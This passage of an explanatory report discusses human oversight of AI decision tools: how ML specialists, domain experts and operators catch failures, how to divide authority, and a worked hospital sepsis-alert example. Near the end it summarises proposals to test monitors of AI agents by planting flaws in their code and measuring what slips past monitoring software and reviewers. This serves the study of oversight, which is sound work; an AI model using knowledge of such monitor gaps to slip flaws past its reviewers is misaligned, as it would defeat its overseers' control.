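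Ben Green argues that policies requiring human oversight can do harm even if nobody blames the overseer, because they can give governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

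By Green's standard, a hospital could not count its doctors' supervision as a safeguard until it had tested whether they caught the system's errors. Article 26 requires overseers to be competent but does not require such a test. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) also considers clinicians' watchfulness unreliable but suggests ways to design systems that support it.

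### Why someone near the decision still needs the power to refuse

A strong reply to these critics is that some errors are visible only to the person handling the case, who may also be the only one with time to act. The emergency nurse who saw a dialysis catheter needed the power to refuse a dangerous treatment immediately. A patient also needs someone who can explain the decision and change it, and a data scientist who knows only the system's average accuracy cannot do that.

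Some operators want this responsibility, along with control over decisions and information about how the AI works. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, with "ultimate responsibility always". It also insists that people must be able to understand and examine how the AI works.

These are good reasons to give operators the power to refuse, but they do not show that a system is safe or justify holding operators responsible for failures they could not have seen. A doctor who ignores obvious bleeding because an AI tool cleared the scan should be held responsible. But that doctor could hardly have known that the tool was missing more bleeds than before, while the hospital could have found out by pooling its cases.

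The law only partly follows this division. In the EU, deployers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them, and device manufacturers already have to report worsening trends. In the United States, the developer of exempt decision-support software has no such duty under the device rules, so a hospital that wants someone to watch for a decline must arrange this itself.

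## How should understanding and authority be divided among the three groups?

The law leaves most organisations free to build oversight around ML specialists, domain experts or operators, or to combine them. Relying on any one group leaves gaps that another can fill, so a combination is usually better. But it works only if the people who notice a failure can act on it or quickly reach someone who can.

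### The three designs compared

| | Specialist-centred | Expert-centred | Operator-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | Dataset shift, shortcuts, unequal accuracy | Wrong targets, bad labels, misread context | Errors that clash with the facts of a case, workflow failures |
| Failures missed | Wrong targets, facts missing from the data | Gradual declines between audits | Most pattern-level failures |
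| Speed | Hours to months, depending on when outcomes arrive | Weeks or months | Seconds to hours |
| Main cost | Scarce specialists and good data | Senior staff's time | Time on every case, and false alarms |
| Independence from the developer | Low if the developer employs the specialists or controls the data | High, unless the experts also supplied the labels | High, but operators may defer to the output |
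| Power to act | Can change the system for everyone, if the organisation controls it | Can change the standard, but needs others to change the system | Can stop one error, if the rules allow it |

A specialist-centred design suits a system that makes many similar decisions whose results soon become known. A small team can watch every ward in a hospital, and one correction can fix a fault everywhere, as when Airbus told airlines to remove a software version. The design fails if the team measures the system against the wrong outcome. Epic's sepsis model looked much better when measured against billing codes than against the Michigan researchers' definition of sepsis.

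The case for relying on domain experts is strongest when people first have to decide what a right answer is, such as in moderating hate speech or choosing which patients need extra care. But the experts must examine a representative sample of cases, not only those that operators or users send them.

Operators make good overseers when they have evidence the system lacks, time to examine that evidence and permission to override the system. A nurse in this position can prevent an injury that the monitoring team would only have counted afterwards. When operators lack independent evidence, their overrides can make an accurate system's results worse.

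### Which group catches which failure?

The next table rates each group on the eight types of failure, using evidence from medicine, aviation and content moderation. "Experiment" means a controlled test of people or models, "cases" means evidence from real systems, and "reasoning" means there is no direct evidence.

| Failure | ML specialist | Domain expert | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-level error | Poor: seldom sees the case (reasoning) | Partial: radiologists rejected about half of the wrong advice (experiment) | Partial with an ambiguous image (experiment), good with a fact the system lacks (cases) |
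| Dataset shift | Good with pooled data (cases) | Partial: can explain a change but needs a large audit to find it (reasoning) | Poor for a loss of accuracy (experiment), good for a surge in alerts (cases) |
| Shortcut | Good with data from other hospitals (experiment) | Partial: recognises a false cue once someone reveals it (cases) | Poor, even with a heat map (experiment) |
| Wrong target | Poor if the test uses the same target (cases) | Good: knows which outcome matters (cases) | Poor: corrects only a little of the resulting bias (cases) |
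| Unequal accuracy | Good if someone chooses the right groups to compare (cases) | Partial: can recognise biased labels (cases) | Poor: sees mistakes but not rates (reasoning) |
| Misread context | Poor without local knowledge (reasoning) | Good: community experts recognised gestures that students missed (experiment) | Good if they know the language and setting (cases) |
| Confusion about what the system is doing | Partial: can redesign a display once users reveal the problem (cases) | Good in simulator tests (experiment) | Poor (experiment) |
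| Workflow failure | Poor: a correct alert looks like a success (reasoning) | Partial: can review what followed an alert (reasoning) | Good (cases) |

No study tested all three groups on the same failing system, so the table can't show how much better one group is than another. It may also be unfair to operators. They have the most ratings based on experiments, partly because it is easy to give a doctor wrong advice in a study, and all of those ratings are poor or partial. Few researchers have tested monitoring teams in the same way. Data scientists noticed fewer than half of the six problems that Kaur and colleagues planted in a model.

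### Who may do what?

The more people an action affects, the more evidence and agreement it should generally require. Changing a threshold affects thousands of cases, so it should require more of both than overriding a single decision. Gaube and colleagues describe this kind of division of authority for automated insulin delivery, in which a pump adjusts doses using readings from a glucose sensor. Patients can reject a suggested dose or switch the automation off. Clinicians adjust the treatment settings after studying past readings, and the manufacturer updates the software.

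A more general version might look like this:

| Group | Must know | May do alone | Must pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML specialist | What data the model learned from, its normal inputs and outputs, and its accuracy for each group | Warn users, repair a data feed, return to an approved earlier version | Any choice between kinds of error, to a domain expert |
| Domain expert in charge | What counts as a correct answer, how people produced the labels, and which errors do most harm | Set the threshold, restrict the system to certain cases, suspend it | Suspected patterns, to an ML specialist |
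| Operator | What the output means, what the system cannot see, and how to work without it | Override a case on specific evidence, stop the system in immediate danger | Overrides with their reasons, repeated errors, and doubts that need a second look |

Setting the threshold for sepsis warnings takes both an ML specialist and a domain expert, as it does in content moderation. If an ML specialist calculates that lowering the threshold would catch ten more patients with sepsis each month but cause 200 more false alarms, a clinician should decide whether the extra warnings are worth the nurses' time.

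Suspending a system should usually be easier than restarting it, because an unnecessary pause tends to do less harm than a dangerous fault. A pause is less harmful only if people can manage without the system. Gaube and colleagues note that many air traffic control organisations keep a basic backup that does just enough to land every aircraft safely. A hospital whose staff no longer screen patients themselves has no such backup, so anyone with the power to switch off an alert also needs a practised alternative.

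Restricting a faulty AI tool is sometimes better than stopping its use completely. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a governance committee can limit a tool to certain groups of patients. Patients whom the fault doesn't affect can then still benefit, but someone has to know which patients those are.

### People who translate between the groups

Some organisations ask a separate group to explain the system to its users. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, by Waardenburg and colleagues, shows how this can go wrong. The researchers spent 31 months studying the Dutch police's use of a learning algorithm that predicted where and when crimes would occur. Intelligence officers, who used to search databases for their colleagues, now had to make the predictions useful to police managers. The data scientists assumed that the officers could do this without understanding how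 the algorithm worked.

The officers could see a square on the map turn red, but not why it did. They searched old crime reports for an explanation and found a possible fault. When a burglary had happened at an unknown time between 8am and 6pm, the algorithm seemed to count it as an 8am burglary, which would explain why it predicted so many in the morning. The officers suggested another way to calculate the times, but the data scientists replied that their own method was the only scientifically proven one. Another officer reported that the system was predicting car burglaries where cars were not allowed, but a data scientist insisted that the place was a parking area.

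The officers eventually stopped relying on the algorithm and secretly replaced its recommendations with their own, using a simpler tool that they could understand. The new recommendations may have been better, but the managers followed them without knowing that the source had changed, so they could not compare them with the algorithm's.

Translators therefore need access to the people who can change the model, and those people must be required to answer them. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic control example, safety engineers find the causes of problems that controllers report and turn them into technical specifications. A specification is more useful to a developer than a complaint that the tool seems wrong.

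Authority also affects whether domain experts help developers. At the fashion company that Narayanan and colleagues studied, the successful project aimed to improve the distribution of products to stores. The ten employees who made distribution decisions all reported to one manager, who told them to arrange interviews with the developers. The unsuccessful project concerned staff schedules. About 180 store managers, who reported to 36 district managers, drew up these schedules. The developers chose nine store managers to interview but reached only five, who had little time for them. Senior management eventually told the developers to stop.

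In the successful project, the developers could rely on the authority of the experts' manager. A hospital could do the same by having its head of nursing set aside time for nurses to help investigate a model. Authority may not be enough, however, since distribution was also the ten employees' main task, whereas scheduling was a minor part of the store managers' work.

One early meeting between the groups is unlikely to be enough. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) followed the developers of an AI system for hiring, who repeatedly switched between excluding the experts' knowledge and bringing it back in. It concluded that machine learning and domain expertise depended on each other.

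### How combined oversight fails

Two overseers can catch fewer errors than one if each relies on the other. Suppose two people would each catch 60% of a system's errors if they worked alone, and their misses are independent. Together they should catch 84%. If each relaxes because the other is also checking, and catches only 30%, together they will catch 51%.

In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, a hiring manager checks individual applicants' interviews for poor sound and transcription errors, while a technician monitors accuracy and fairness across all applicants. A problem with certain accents could go unchecked if the manager assumes that the technician's figures would reveal it and the technician assumes that the manager listens to the recordings. Writing down who checks accents, and how often, would remove the ambiguity. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, people who tried overseeing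 an AI grading system also wanted a clear account of their responsibilities, as well as contact with other overseers.

Reports can go unanswered because nobody planned what to do with them. When the British hospital trust in *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* introduced a tool for detecting fractures, it scored only two out of five on its own checklist for monitoring and stopping the tool, and a system for prostate scans scored one. Staff rated their own projects, so the scores are approximate, but the trust developed its monitoring arrangements only after problems appeared.

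In other cases, someone sees the problem but lacks the authority to correct it. The Californian nurse who doubted a sepsis alert needed a physician's approval to override it, and the Boeing test pilot who found an MCAS activation catastrophic did not control the aircraft's design. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) proposes that hospitals name a clinical owner for each AI tool and agree in advance when to restrict, pause or withdraw it.

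Ngwu would also delay a launch if nobody had the capacity to act on the output. For example, when an AI tool finds signs of a weak heart in a routine ECG, the patient should get an ultrasound scan to confirm or rule out the problem. If the tool flags 100 patients a week and the hospital can do only 20 extra scans, even a well-informed doctor can't get them all scanned. Ngwu's framework is a proposal, and the paper illustrates it with a hypothetical example.

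### Testing overseers with planted errors

An organisation can plant errors to find out whether its overseers catch them. Airports do this because real weapons and bombs are too rare to show how well security staff search X-ray images. Software adds pictures of threats to some images of passengers' bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require these tests, which help identify staff who miss too many threats.

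Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that some planted images look unrealistic, which could make the tests less effective. Staff might learn to recognise a badly inserted gun and still miss a real one. An airport also has to count false alarms, though its staff can flag bags fairly readily because a flagged bag goes to a second search, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains.

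*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used planted errors to test people checking an AI system's work. Twelve experts with teaching experience reviewed the system's scores for teaching videos, after the researchers had changed some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The researchers warned the experts that the system could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct scores. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh, though with only 26 errors this difference may be due to chance.

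Dong and colleagues originally changed 34 scores but discarded eight of them because the experts could not have verified the error from the video or because expert opinion on it was unclear. A hospital that planted errors without such a check might blame its doctors for missing things that weren't wrong.

Overseers' own assessments of their performance are no substitute for a test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code without any visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these faults were often highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not reveal the faults, and others saw evidence of a fault but misinterpreted it.

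The planted error should match the failure that the overseer is supposed to catch. These are suggestions for the eight types:

| Failure | What to plant | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Case-level error | Wrong outputs among practice cases | Share caught, and share of correct outputs rejected |
| Dataset shift | Altered measurements in a copy of the data | Share of shifts detected, and the delay |
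| Shortcut | A false cue in a test model | Share of cues found without a hint |
| Wrong target | A plan for a model that predicts an unsuitable outcome | Share of reviewers who object |
| Unequal accuracy | Extra errors for one group | Share detected, by size of group and of difference |
| Misread context | Examples that depend on local knowledge | Share caught in each language or setting |
| Confusion about what the system is doing | An unexpected change of mode in a simulator | Share noticed, and the delay |
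| Workflow failure | A test alert during a busy shift | Share that staff deal with in time |

An overall detection rate would hide the differences between these failures and could give a false impression of individual staff. If a nurse catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the nurse's true detection rate is about 48% to 85%. If a whole team catches the same 70% of 200 planted errors, the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%. The rate in real work is probably lower, because real errors are rarer.

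Organisations should also test the whole chain of oversight. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a hidden security weakness in computer code, in the work of AI agents and counting how many get past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. If the software flags 80% of the flaws and reviewers recognise 70% of those, the company catches only 56%. The paper also proposes separately measuring the time from the agent's action to the flag, from flag to review, and from review to fix. A company that flags a problem within a minute but takes a week to read the flag needs more reviewers or fewer false alarms rather than faster software.

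Such tests are harder to run than an ordinary compliance check. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) points out that they require expertise in empirical methods and user studies. A checklist is easier to use, but it can show only that a nurse has an override button, not whether the nurse uses it on the right alerts. In a hospital, planted errors should stay in practice records or simulations, because a false alert about a real patient could lead to unnecessary treatment.

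### Worked example: a hospital sepsis alert

Suppose that a hospital admits 100 patients a day, six of whom have sepsis. Its AI system raises alerts for 15 patients a day and catches 80% of the sepsis cases. The hospital has an ML specialist on call and a senior doctor, the sepsis lead, who is responsible for the alert and has a deputy. It might assign the work as follows, with time limits that suit its own staff:

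| Failure | First to notice | Signal | Time limit | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-level error | Treating nurse | The patient's condition contradicts the alert, or the patient looks septic without one | 15 minutes to reach a doctor | Nurse can hold a treatment, doctor decides |
| Misread context | Treating nurse or doctor | Another illness, such as leukaemia, explains the abnormal results | Same shift | Doctor for the patient, sepsis lead for the rule |
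| Dataset shift | ML specialist | Inputs go missing, or the alert rate changes | 6 hours for inputs, 3 days for the alert rate | Sepsis lead |
| Shortcut | ML specialist | Accuracy falls at another hospital or among matched patients | Before launch and each update | Governance committee |
| Wrong target | Sepsis lead | Patients' charts don't match the recorded diagnoses | Before launch, then yearly | Governance committee |
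| Unequal accuracy | ML specialist | The system misses more cases in one group | Every three months | Sepsis lead |
| Confusion about what the system is doing | Nurse in charge | The screen shows an old score or paused alerts | Start of each shift | Nurse in charge, who starts manual screening |
| Workflow failure | Nurse in charge | Nobody has answered an alert | 30 minutes | Nurse in charge for the shift, sepsis lead for lasting changes |

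One night, the laboratory updates its software, and results for lactate, a substance that often rises in severe sepsis, stop reaching the model. The system now catches only 60% of sepsis cases and raises ten alerts a day. Nurses may welcome the drop in alerts.

Normally, 40% of new patients have a lactate result. After 20 admissions, or about five hours, none has one in the model's data. The probability of this happening by chance is 0.6²⁰, or about one in 27,000, so an automatic check notifies the ML specialist. The specialist finds that the laboratory still has the results and calls the sepsis lead. Neither knows yet how many patients the system is missing.

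The sepsis lead should leave the alert on, even though the lead has the authority to suspend it, because it still catches more than half of the cases. The lead should also warn every ward that patients without an alert may still have sepsis, and have nurses screen patients by hand. Technicians then repair the connection. The ML specialist reruns the model on the patients admitted during the fault and sends the wards a list of those who should have had an alert.

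Without the check on inputs, the hospital would have noticed the problem much later. By the formula used earlier for the head-scan tool, detecting the fall in the alert rate from 15% to 10% would take about 280 admissions, or three days. Confirming the fall in sensitivity directly would take about 29 sepsis cases, or five days, plus time to review the charts. During those five days, about six more patients with sepsis would have had no alert. The sepsis lead should therefore have the authority to warn the wards before anyone has proved that accuracy has fallen.

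A single wrong decision is handled differently. Suppose the alert is correct but the standard fluid order could harm a patient on dialysis, as in Adam Hart's case. The nurse holds the fluid and calls a doctor, who must respond within 15 minutes, so the delay is short if the nurse is mistaken. If the nurse is right, the doctor can start antibiotics and choose a safer amount of fluid.

The nurse records "dialysis" as the reason for the override, and the report reaches the sepsis lead the next working day. The ML specialist searches the past year's 5,500 alerts for other dialysis patients and finds 150. Their charts show that the alerts were about as accurate as for other patients, but several of the dialysis patients received too much fluid. Retraining the model would not fix this. The sepsis lead changes the standard order so that a doctor must approve the amount of fluid for anyone on dialysis,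 and tells the nurse about the change.
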